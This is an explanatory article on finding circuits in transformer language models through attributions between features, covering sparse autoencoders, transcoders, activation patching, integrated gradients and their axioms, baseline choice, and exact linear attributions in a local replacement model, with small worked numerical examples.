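# Finding circuits in neural networks from attributions between features

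## Features, circuits and the idea of searching by attribution

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. Nobody writes the procedure that a trained network carries out, so researchers try to recover it piece by piece. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as detecting that the subject of a sentence is plural and then favouring a plural verb. One way to look for circuits is to compute, for pairs of internal variables, how much of the later variable's value to credit to the earlier one. This number is called an attribution. Researchers then keep the pairs with large attributions.

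### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each consisting of an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that after layer $i$ the vector at a given token position is

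$$r_i = r_{i-1} + a_i + m_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the attention block's output and $m_i$ the MLP block's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever an early layer adds to it stays available to every later layer unless something in between cancels it. At the end, a linear map turns the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, which fix the probabilities of the next token.

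An MLP block works on each token position separately. It maps the stream into a wider set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and maps the result back. Attention blocks carry information between positions. An attention block contains several heads, each of which computes how much to draw on every earlier position (its attention pattern) and what to copy from there. Once the pattern is fixed, the copying is linear. Reading from the stream and adding to it are also linear, up to a rescaling step, so one can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one. The resulting weights, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, describe the extent to which the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

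### From neurons to features

Tracing a computation requires variables to trace. Neurons, the obvious candidates, are awkward to use because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes a connection between two neurons hard to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for this property, called polysemanticity, in both neurons and attention heads.

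The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here means a direction or learned unit in a layer's activations that is treated as a single variable. Dimensions are scarce in a transformer's residual stream, through which its layers communicate. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data, in one case with five features and only two dimensions. When the features were sparse (seldom active), the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, along overlapping directions. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though, because they also appear when the feature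 directions are perfectly separate but rotated away from the neuron axes, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Under either explanation, directions are better units than neurons, and the problem is to find the right ones.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns such directions from data. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, computes a long list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from them:

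$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k.$$

Here $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the directions that detect each feature, $d_k$ is the direction that feature $k$ contributes to the reconstruction, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features.

SAEs are limited for circuit work because they describe what a layer's activations contain but not how the layer produced them. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between the SAE features before an MLP block and those after it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this with transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder is wide and sparsely active, but it learns to predict the MLP block's output from the block's input, so it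 can replace the block. Its features then connect to one another without passing through the original neurons. Changing the objective need not reduce quality. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained SAEs and transcoders with identical architectures on an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], and the transcoders matched or slightly beat the SAEs on accuracy at equal sparsity in all six comparisons.

Neither tool is guaranteed to find the features the network itself uses. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They add that a feature with an excellent verbal description may play no part in the computation. There is also a case for going back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied subject-verb agreement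 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP block's output. They instead used the neurons inside the block, before the map back to the stream, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form while the other MLP neurons were held at their average values. This is evidence against the assumption that a circuit built from neurons must be huge, but the sentences came from four simple templates, so the result does not show that neurons are easy to interpret in general.

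### Circuits, and the direct test of a connection

The whole computation can be represented as a graph whose nodes are features, with an edge from each source feature to every later target feature that it contributes to. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) observe in *Circuit Tracing* that the original definition used directions in activation space as nodes and the weights between them as edges, while later papers often accept any network component as a node and any attribution or intervention result as an edge weight. Two published circuits for the same behaviour can therefore differ because the researchers measured different things. Many papers, including that of Arora and colleagues, also count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes.

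To explain anything, an edge should mark a functional connection, one through which changing the source would change the target on inputs the model actually receives. The direct way to test this is to change the source's activation and measure what changes downstream. Ablation sets the activation to a fixed value, such as zero or its mean over a dataset. Activation patching replaces it with the value it takes on another input.

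In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives an example from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct next word is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Nanda ran the model on the corrupted prompt, replaced the residual stream at one layer and position with its clean value, and measured how far the logits moved back towards "Mary". In the early layers, the effect came from the position of the repeated name. Around layers 7 and 8 it moved to the final position, which shows where the model passes the information along. The experiment doesn't show how the model predicts that a name should come next, because the next word is a name in both prompts.

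The direction of the patch also matters. Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run is a kind of ablation, and tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean activation. Suppose a target fires only when features A and B are both active, and both are missing from the corrupted run. Restoring just one of them does not make the target fire, but removing either from the clean run stops it. If either feature is sufficient alone, restoring one makes the target fire, and removing one from the clean run does not stop it. Even direct interventions therefore need interpretation, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains what evidence they provide about circuits.

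Testing a single edge requires path patching, a finer version of patching in which the experimenter alters the source's output only in the copy that the target receives. Even patching every component takes a number of runs proportional to the number of components, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) say in *AtP* that this may take too much compute for the largest language models. For edges, the number of runs grows as the square of the number of components. Two layers with 10,000 features each have 100 million source-target pairs. At a thousand runs a second, testing every pair would take a little over a day on one input and about three years on a thousand inputs. If only the targets' own values matter, the experimenter can ablate one source and record all 10,000 targets together, which reduces the total to 10,000 runs per input. Measuring how each connection affects the model's output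 still requires a separate run for every pair.

Real feature sets are much larger. Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model, which makes nearly 50 trillion pairs across layers. Sparsity greatly reduces the number of pairs that matter for a given prompt, since only around a hundred features are active at each token position and an inactive source contributes nothing. Even so, they report that a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

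### The search in five steps

Gradients can estimate the effects of interventions with less computation than running them. A single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, gives the rate at which a chosen quantity changes with each earlier activation. Researchers can use these rates to score many connections, then run interventions only on the few that look important.

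1. Choose the features in each layer: SAE or transcoder features, neurons, or some other set of directions.
2. Score each pair of source and target on each input.
3. Aggregate the scores over many inputs into one number per pair.
4. Keep a subgraph, usually the edges above some cut-off.
5. Test the subgraph by ablating or patching its parts.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation. Decomposition corresponds to step 1 and validation to step 5. Description, which means saying what each feature represents, is mostly a separate task, and a search can return a correct circuit whose features nobody can interpret.

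In an invented example, an early layer has three features: A (the subject is plural), B (the noun nearest the verb is plural) and C (the text is about sport). A later layer has two: P (a plural verb comes next) and Q (a sporting term comes later in the sentence). Suppose that $P = 2A + 0.5B$ and $Q = 0.1A + 1.5C$. Each pair's score is the source feature's activation times its weight in the target's equation. On "The athletes near the car", A and C are 1 and B is 0. On "The parents near the cars", A and B are 1 and C is 0.

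| Edge | First sentence | Second sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → P | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B → P | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C → P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A → Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B → Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C → Q | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

A cut-off of 0.5 leaves two edges, A → P and C → Q. Ablating A on the first sentence takes P from 2 to 0, as the score predicts. The discarded edge B → P is also real. On "The parent near the cars", it would be the only thing pushing the model towards the wrong verb. Neither sentence in the dataset shows this, so the edge looks negligible.

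### Where the idea came from

The first attribution methods divided the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input, such as pixels or words. Researchers developed them as image classifiers grew in the 2010s and people wanted to know why a model had made a particular decision. One of the best known is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Game theorists had long studied the same underlying problem in the form of how to divide a joint payoff among cooperating players.

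Researchers next applied attribution to parts inside the network. Nanda traces activation patching to a study of gender bias in which researchers swapped the activations of single heads and layers between prompts about a nurse and a doctor. In a project at the AI company Anthropic in early 2022, he developed attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of every possible patch between a pair of prompts. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, there are 120,000 combinations of head and position to patch, and Nanda estimated that the method reduces the computation about 30,000-fold. He suggested using it to generate hypotheses that could then be checked with stricter methods. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager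 and Conmy, 2023) applied the approximation to finding circuits and reported better results than the existing automated methods, which relied on actual patching.

Those circuits still consisted of heads and other large components. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built theirs from SAE features, and Dunefsky and colleagues did the same with transcoders a few months later. Ameisen and colleagues then drew graphs of feature-to-feature contributions for single prompts. These methods have precedents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace SAEs to decades of work on sparse coding, and liken circuit discovery to efforts in the 1990s to extract finite state machines from recurrent networks. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that most current graphs explain why the model favoured a particular next token. The target of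 an attribution can just as well be a feature in a middle layer.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post from an AI safety organisation, describes searching across a dataset for variables with strong attributions between each other on average. The hope is that these strong averages pick out functional connections. They did in the invented example, but only because each target was a weighted sum, for which the attribution score equals the effect of ablation to zero. Suppose instead that P equals 1 whenever A or B is active. Both are active on the second sentence, so a method that splits the credit evenly gives each of them a half, yet ablating either one alone leaves P at 1. This leaves open the question of when a strong score shows that one feature drives another.

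## Scoring one pair of features on one input

Ablation and credit-splitting give different results for A and B because they measure different things, and researchers' edge scores differ in the same way.

### Three scores

For a fixed input, let $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ be the activations of the source features and $t = F(s)$ the activation of the target feature, where $F$ is everything the network computes between the two layers. Every score measures the sources' contributions relative to baseline activations $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$, which we take to be zero for now.

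The ablation effect is what the target loses when source $j$ alone goes to its baseline:

$$\text{Abl}_j = F(s) - F(s_1, \dots, s_{j-1}, b_j, s_{j+1}, \dots, s_n).$$

Gradient times activation replaces the intervention with a slope:

$$\text{Grad}_j = (s_j - b_j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}(s).$$

This score extrapolates the target's response to a tiny change in the source over the whole distance to the baseline. Attribution patching uses the same calculation, but takes the source's activation on another input as the baseline and reverses the sign.

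Integrated gradients average the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual activations:

$$\text{IG}_j = (s_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}\big(b + \alpha(s - b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed this score for a network's inputs in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and the same formula applies to features in hidden layers. The target changes as all the sources move together, in proportion, from the baseline to their actual values. The score adds up the part of that change that comes through source $j$ at each point along the way.

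If source $j$ rose alone, with the others held at their full values, the same integral would equal the ablation effect exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. So integrated gradients differ from ablation only because the sources rise together. Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching, and the estimate is exact when the target is a sum of separate contributions, one from each source.

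Scoring all pairs of features between two layers of 10,000 features each takes 10,000 forward passes with ablation, one per source. Gradient times activation takes one forward pass and 10,000 backward passes, because each backward pass covers every source but only one target. Integrated gradients repeat this at each of $N$ points on the line, so the ten points that Marks and colleagues use require 100,000 backward passes. Gradients therefore save no compute over ablation when scoring all pairs, but they do when there are few targets, such as a single output of the model.

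According to replies to a comment on Apollo Research's post, integrated gradients are slower than ablation for a single pair of features. For all pairs between two layers of $d$ features, the replies give a count of $d^2$ forward passes for ablation and $dN$ forward and backward passes for integrated gradients. But these counts are for different measurements, since the $d^2$ passes measure each edge's effect on the model's loss, while integrated gradients between features measure only the effect on the target. The replies also mention custom code that exploits the form of the step between the layers. For instance, if that step is one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, the slopes follow directly from the weights and no backward pass is necessary.

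### An AND and an OR

ReLU returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The target $\text{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 - 1)$ behaves like a logical AND, because it stays at zero unless both sources are on. When both sources are 1, the target is 1. Removing either source takes it to 0, so each has an ablation effect of 1. The target's slope with respect to each source is also 1, so gradient times activation gives each source a score of 1. On the straight path used for integrated gradients, both sources equal $\alpha$ and the target is $\text{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. The slope with respect to each source is 0 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1 after that, so integrated gradients give each source a score of 0.5.

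The target $\min(1, s_1 + s_2)$ behaves like an OR. When both sources are 1, its value is again 1, but removing either source doesn't change it and its slope is zero, so ablation and gradient times activation both give each source a score of 0. Along the integration path, the target rises until $\alpha = 0.5$ and is flat afterwards, so integrated gradients again give each source 0.5.

| Target | Sources | Target's value | Ablation effect | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients |
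|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 - 1)$ | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\min(1, s_1 + s_2)$ | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\text{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 - 1)$ | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.17 |
| $\min(s_1, s_2)$ | 1, 3 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Integrated gradients find the OR edges that the other two scores miss. But they give the AND and the OR the same scores, although the AND target needs both sources and the OR target needs only one. A researcher therefore can't predict from a score of 0.5 what will happen when she ablates the source.

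The failure on OR led Sundararajan and colleagues to their method. Their example is a network with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is the OR target above with $x$ as the sum of its sources. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but the gradient at 2 is zero. The same problem occurs in Inception V4, an image classifier. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracks its output for the correct class as an image fades in from the baseline. The output rises at small values of $\alpha$ and barely changes after that.

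The last two rows show that ablation and gradient times activation agree in the first two only by coincidence. With the second source at half strength, the AND target can fall by only 0.5, but the gradient extrapolates to a fall of 1 for the first source. The gradient-based scores do worse on $\min(s_1, s_2)$, another kind of AND. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $s_1$, the smaller and therefore limiting source, while the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives each source 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example to compare the two methods, call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. For finding circuits, though, crediting only the limiting source has a drawback, because the edge from $s_2$ gets a score of zero even though setting $s_2$ to zero would reduce the target to zero.

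Small changes can also flip the result. At $(1, 1.01)$ all the credit for $\min(s_1, s_2)$ goes to $s_1$, and at $(1.01, 1)$ it all goes to $s_2$. When the two sources are exactly equal, the whole path lies on the line $s_1 = s_2$, where the function has no gradient. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) describes this difficulty for $\max(x, y)$, and the same holds for the minimum.

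### Counting the bias as a source

The $-1$ in the AND target is a bias, a constant that the network adds whatever the input. So far it has stayed fixed while the sources rose from zero. It could instead be treated as a third source, $s_3 = 1$, which has weight $-1$ and also rises from zero. The target along the path would then be $\text{ReLU}(\alpha + \alpha - \alpha) = \alpha$, with no flat stretch. The slopes would be 1, 1 and $-1$ along the whole path, so the integrated gradients would have the same values and still sum to 1, the target's value.

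Making the same change to the OR target, with the cap of 1 as a third source, gives $\min(\alpha, 2\alpha) = \alpha$. The cap sets the output at every point of the path, so the two real sources now score 0 and the constant gets all the credit.

In both cases integrated gradients become identical to gradient times activation, and this holds for any ReLU layer once every bias counts as a source. Shrinking all the sources in proportion then shrinks the input to each ReLU in proportion, so no ReLU switches on or off along the way and the slope never changes. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method from Apollo Research for finding features and the connections between them, uses this result. It folds the biases into the activations so that each layer maps zero to zero, then skips the integral and evaluates the gradient once, at the actual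 activations. It does the same for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, where the shortcut is only approximate. Skipping the integral saves a lot of compute, but for a ReLU layer it also brings back the blind spot for OR that integrated gradients were supposed to remove.

### Axioms and paths

With several scores on offer, one would like a reason to prefer one. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of mixed up three things: a faulty attribution method, a misbehaving model, and artefacts of perturbing the data. They therefore argued from axioms, properties that any attribution $A_j$ ought to have. Apollo Research starts from four of them:

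- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function from sources to target receive the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores sum to the target's change from its value at the baseline, $\sum_j A_j = F(s) - F(b)$.
- Sensitivity: if the target does not depend on a source at all, that source scores zero.
- Linearity: if $F = pG + qH$, then $F$'s scores are $p$ times $G$'s plus $q$ times $H$'s.

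Implementation invariance applies only to the computation between the two chosen layers, which the score treats as a black box, so it is compatible with studying how networks implement things. Ablation effects, gradient times activation and integrated gradients all satisfy it, along with sensitivity and linearity. They differ on completeness. The AND and OR targets each rise by 1 from the baseline, and integrated gradients sum to 1 for both, but ablation effects sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR.

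Many other scores satisfy all four axioms. Take any path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the actual activations, straight or not, and credit each source with the change that comes through it along the way:

$$A_j^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_j'(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

This is a path method, and integrated gradients is the path method that uses a straight line. The scores can depend heavily on the path. In the AND example, turning on $s_1$ first does not change the target, so $s_1$ gets 0. Turning on $s_2$ next raises the target to 1, so $s_2$ gets all the credit. The opposite order reverses the scores, and averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value. A source's ablation effect is the credit it receives when it is turned on last. Different sources come last on different paths, so their ablation effects need not add up to the total change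 in the target.

The theory behind this comes from economics, where $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting the demands $x$ of several users of a shared service, who must divide that cost. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that, under suitable conditions, every additive way of dividing it is a weighted combination of path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the result to neural networks. They claimed that only path methods satisfy the four axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike.

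Apollo Research gives a different reason for the straight line. The activations in a hidden layer form a vector, and the vector space itself has no preferred axes. If we rotate the axes so that the activation vector points along the first one, all the other coordinates are zero. A fifth axiom, consistency under coordinate transformations, then requires the first coordinate to receive all the credit.

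The straight path meets this requirement because it never leaves the first axis. To rule out the alternatives, the post constructs a target that grows with distance along the line and drops off steeply to either side. If a path leaves the line early and returns later, the target falls a little when the path leaves and rises more when it returns, because the target is larger farther along the line. The sideways direction therefore gets positive credit, although the activation vector has no component in that direction. No path that only moves towards its endpoint can produce negative sideways credit here, so averaging several such paths can't cancel the error.

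### How far the uniqueness argument goes

The fifth axiom singles out the straight line only if the path rotates with the axes, so that the scores before and after the rotation are for the same path. The axiom's wording leaves out this condition. Without it, a method could choose a new path in the rotated coordinates and pass the test whatever path it used in the original ones, because only one coordinate differs from the baseline after the rotation and any path without backtracking must then be a straight line. The Shapley value also passes in this way.

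Friedman's theorem is a more serious weak point because it assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that bills are never negative. In a neural network, activations can fall as well as rise, and attributions can have either sign. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the theorem does not transfer to this setting. Methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, and some of these methods are not averages over paths that always move forwards. The paper repairs the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no source score below zero if the target never falls as any source moves from its baseline towards its actual value.

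With this assumption, Apollo Research's step about cancellation is valid. But the post's list of axioms does not include it, and in hidden layers it excludes conductance, a method that people use and that Lundstrom and colleagues discuss. Conductance moves the network's original input in a straight line and uses the hidden activations that result. These activations trace a curve that can rise and then fall. This curve is arguably the more natural choice, since the network produces every point on it.

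Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the claim that only the straight-line path treats interchangeable inputs alike. They constructed another path that does so, which is straight when two inputs have the same baseline value and the same actual value, and bends otherwise. They concede that it is artificial and see no reason to use it. The counterexample doesn't affect Apollo Research's argument, which relies on rotations rather than symmetry.

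Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved several corrected versions. One adds affine scale invariance to symmetry, so that changing an input's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the scores. Among methods that use a single forward-moving path, only the one with a straight path meets both conditions. Another version starts from how a method should treat products. For $x_1^{100} x_2$, with both inputs at 2 and the baseline at zero, integrated gradients give $x_1$ a share of 100/101, in proportion to the number of times it appears in the product, while the Shapley value gives each input half.

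The case for the rotation axiom is strongest for raw activations, or for features that are no more numerous than the layer's dimensions, as Bushnaq and colleagues assume. It is weaker for a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to find preferred directions, because rotating the list of feature activations would mix the variables that training separated. Scale invariance seems a better fit because the units of a feature's activation are a convention, since doubling the activation and halving the feature's direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. But the Shapley value is also unaffected by a change of units. The theorem excludes it only because it averages over many paths, and in practice it has too many orderings to compute. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best attribution method is unlikely, and point out that no cost-sharing rule can satisfy every desirable property.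 On this evidence, the straight path is a reasonable default, but far from the only reasonable choice.

### The choice of baseline

None of the axioms determines where the path should begin. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input on which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image. Hidden layers have no obvious equivalent, and the usual choices are zero and the mean activation over a dataset.

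For a sparse feature, a baseline of zero means the feature is off. The factor $(s_j - b_j)$ then gives every inactive feature a score of zero, which saves a lot of computation but means that a feature's absence never gets credit for an output. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar level is zero, which would be fatal but gets no credit for the model's prediction of risk if the baseline is also zero. Similarly, a language model could predict "is" partly because its plural-subject feature is inactive, and a zero baseline would leave that edge out. Using the mean as the baseline gives the inactive feature a score, but it also gives scores to thousands of other inactive features.

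Using the mean as the baseline creates another problem, which Apollo Research describes. For credit to add up from layer to layer, the scores for a target should sum to the target's departure from its own baseline. By completeness, they sum to $F(s) - F(b)$. If $b$ is the mean of the sources, $F(b)$ is the target's value at the sources' mean, which usually differs from the target's own mean. Suppose the two sources of the AND target are both 1 on half of the inputs and both 0 on the rest. Each source's mean is 0.5, and at those means the target is $\text{ReLU}(0) = 0$, but the target's own mean is 0.5. On an input where both sources are 1, the scores sum to 1, but the target is only 0.5 above its mean.

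A baseline of zero has the same problem whenever a zero input gives a nonzero output. For example, a sigmoid, a nonlinear function that squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, returns 0.5 at zero. Folding in the biases solves this for the layers that Bushnaq and colleagues study, but the constants then receive part of the attribution. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline.

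We can solve part of the problem by drawing many baselines from the data, computing integrated gradients from each, and averaging the results. In the version of completeness that Lundstrom and colleagues give for this method, the scores sum to $F(s)$ minus the average of $F$ over the baselines. If the baselines come from the same dataset, that average is the target's own mean, so the scores at different layers again have the same sum. In the AND example, half of the baselines have both sources off and give scores of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other half are identical to the input and give 0 and 0. The averages are 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 0.5 as they should. Using many baselines takes more computation because the estimate needs more samples to converge.

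There is little evidence on which baseline works best, and it comes from images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* scored the pixels of 1,000 images using several baselines, then removed the top-scoring pixels and measured how far the output fell. Training images and uniform random noise did better than most baselines. Blurred images did equally well when the experimenters removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline does better when it matches the way the test removes pixels. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the highlighted region, all the methods did about equally well and only slightly better than random scores, and the article does not name a best baseline.

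For circuits, the question under study can sometimes determine the baseline. Marks and colleagues compare pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and use the activations on one as the baseline for the other. The scores then reflect what differs between the two, here whether the subject is singular or plural, rather than everything that makes the features active. When they have only one input, they use zero as the baseline.

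### Is completeness worth requiring?

A commenter on Apollo Research's post rejected the basis of the approach. The commenter argued that the derivative at the baseline, whether zero or the mean, is of no interest, and that nobody needs completeness and no reasonable method achieves it. The commenter said the same of dividing credit in general, for example in decision-making. The researchers asked whether this scepticism extended to Shapley values in ordinary coalition games. They defended completeness as a way to normalise attributions, since unbounded scores can hardly be called attributions, but added that they were not especially confident.

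Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so the normalisation argument proves less than it seems to. If the target is 1, scores of 100 and $-99$ satisfy completeness, just as 0.5 and 0.5 do. In the AND example, including the bias gives scores of 1, 1 and $-1$, which also sum to the target of 1. Completeness is still useful for checking the arithmetic. With the bias fixed and the ten evenly spaced points that Marks and colleagues use, starting at the baseline, the two AND inputs each score 0.4. These scores sum to 0.8 instead of 1, so ten points are too few.

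The two examples support opposite conclusions about whether to count the derivative near the baseline. In the AND example, the scores drop from 1 to 0.5 because the target is flat while both sources are below half strength, a state the model may never be in. The commenter has a good case here, because each source is fully necessary and the lower score reflects only how the function behaves at unrealistic activations. In the OR example, the whole score comes from that same lower half of the path, so ignoring it would remove both edges and the only sign that the sources matter.

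Much of the trouble comes from making one number per source carry the effect of two sources acting together. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose giving the interaction a number of its own. They average over a distribution of inputs, but with a single baseline of zero their term for a pair reduces to

$$F(s_1, s_2) - F(s_1, 0) - F(0, s_2) + F(0, 0).$$

For the AND, each source contributes 0 alone and the interaction is 1. For the OR, each contributes 1 alone and the interaction is $-1$. Both sets of scores sum to the target's value of 1, so completeness holds, and the scores now distinguish the AND from the OR. The compute required grows with the number of pairs. A hundred active sources make 4,950 pairs, which is feasible on one input, but 10,000 sources make about 50 million. Groups of three or more sources can also interact.

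MacLeod and colleagues also suggest a check that takes less compute, which is to ablate a set of components together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. Removing both sources lowers the target by 1 in either example. The separate effects sum to 2 for the AND, which needs both sources, and to 0 for the OR, which needs only one. A match would be weaker evidence than a mismatch, since it could mean that there are no interactions or that several cancel.

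## Exact linear attributions through transcoders

The three scores differed for the AND and the OR because neither target is a linear function of its sources. For a weighted sum, all three scores are the same and don't depend on a choice of path. A transformer isn't linear, but for a single prompt researchers can build a substitute that produces the same output and connects its features linearly. Attributions between features in the substitute are exact, although the substitute only approximates how the transformer computes its output.

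### Removing the nonlinear steps

Between one layer and a later one, a vector passes through three kinds of nonlinear operation: the MLP blocks, the calculation of the attention patterns, and normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each block. Ameisen and colleagues remove all three by rewriting the model for the prompt they want to explain:

1. Replace each MLP block with transcoder features.
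2. Add back the reconstruction error (the block's actual output on this prompt minus the transcoder's) as a fixed vector at each layer and token position.
3. Hold the attention patterns at the values observed on this prompt, which leaves only the heads' linear copying.
4. Hold the normalisation denominators at their observed values too.

They call the result the local replacement model. Its activations and logits match the original model's exactly on this prompt, but generally not on others, because the error vectors and frozen values come from this prompt.

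Adding the error vectors makes the output match the original model's exactly, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence of the transcoder's quality. Without them, and with attention and normalisation running as usual, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model reproduced the model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial ones. Each error vector appears in the graph as an error node, which nobody can interpret and which has edges to later features but none from earlier ones.

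The only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation function, such as a ReLU. Researchers attribute the input to that function, called the preactivation, because it is an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes plus a constant. *DifFRACT* points out that this works even for an inactive feature, whose activation is zero but whose preactivation still measures how far the feature is from switching on.

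### The weight of an edge

Let $a_s$ be the activation of source feature $s$, $d_s$ the direction it adds to the stream (its decoder vector), and $e_t$ the direction to which target feature $t$ responds (its encoder vector). The edge from $s$ to $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = e_t^\top J_{s\to t}\,d_s.$$

The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ describes how a vector added at the source's layer and position arrives at the target's. It is a sum over all the linear routes between them. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix. The frozen normalisation denominators rescale the vector along the way. The target's preactivation is then

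$$h_t = c_t + \sum_s A_{s\to t},$$

where $c_t$ collects the biases. The sum also includes edges from the token embeddings and the error vectors, for which the vector itself takes the place of $a_s d_s$. Since the biases stay in a separate constant, they take none of the credit, unlike in the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

In this invented example, the residual stream has two dimensions, and the target feature has encoder vector $(2, 1)$ and a bias of $-1$. Features X and Y are active at the target's own token position. Z is active at an earlier position, and an attention head carries its output to the target's position. The head turns any vector $(p, q)$ into $(q, 0)$ and multiplies it by an attention weight of 0.5. We ignore normalisation and the token embeddings for now.

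| Source | Activation | Decoder vector | Vector arriving at the target | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | (1, −1) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| Y | 2 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | −2 |
| Z | 4 | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 |
| Error vector | – | – | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The edges add up to 5.5, and the bias brings the preactivation to 4.5. Removing X lowers it to 1.5, a fall of 3, which is equal to X's edge. Removing X and Z together lowers it to −2.5. The ReLU turns that into 0, so the feature's activation falls by 4.5 even though the two edges sum to 7.

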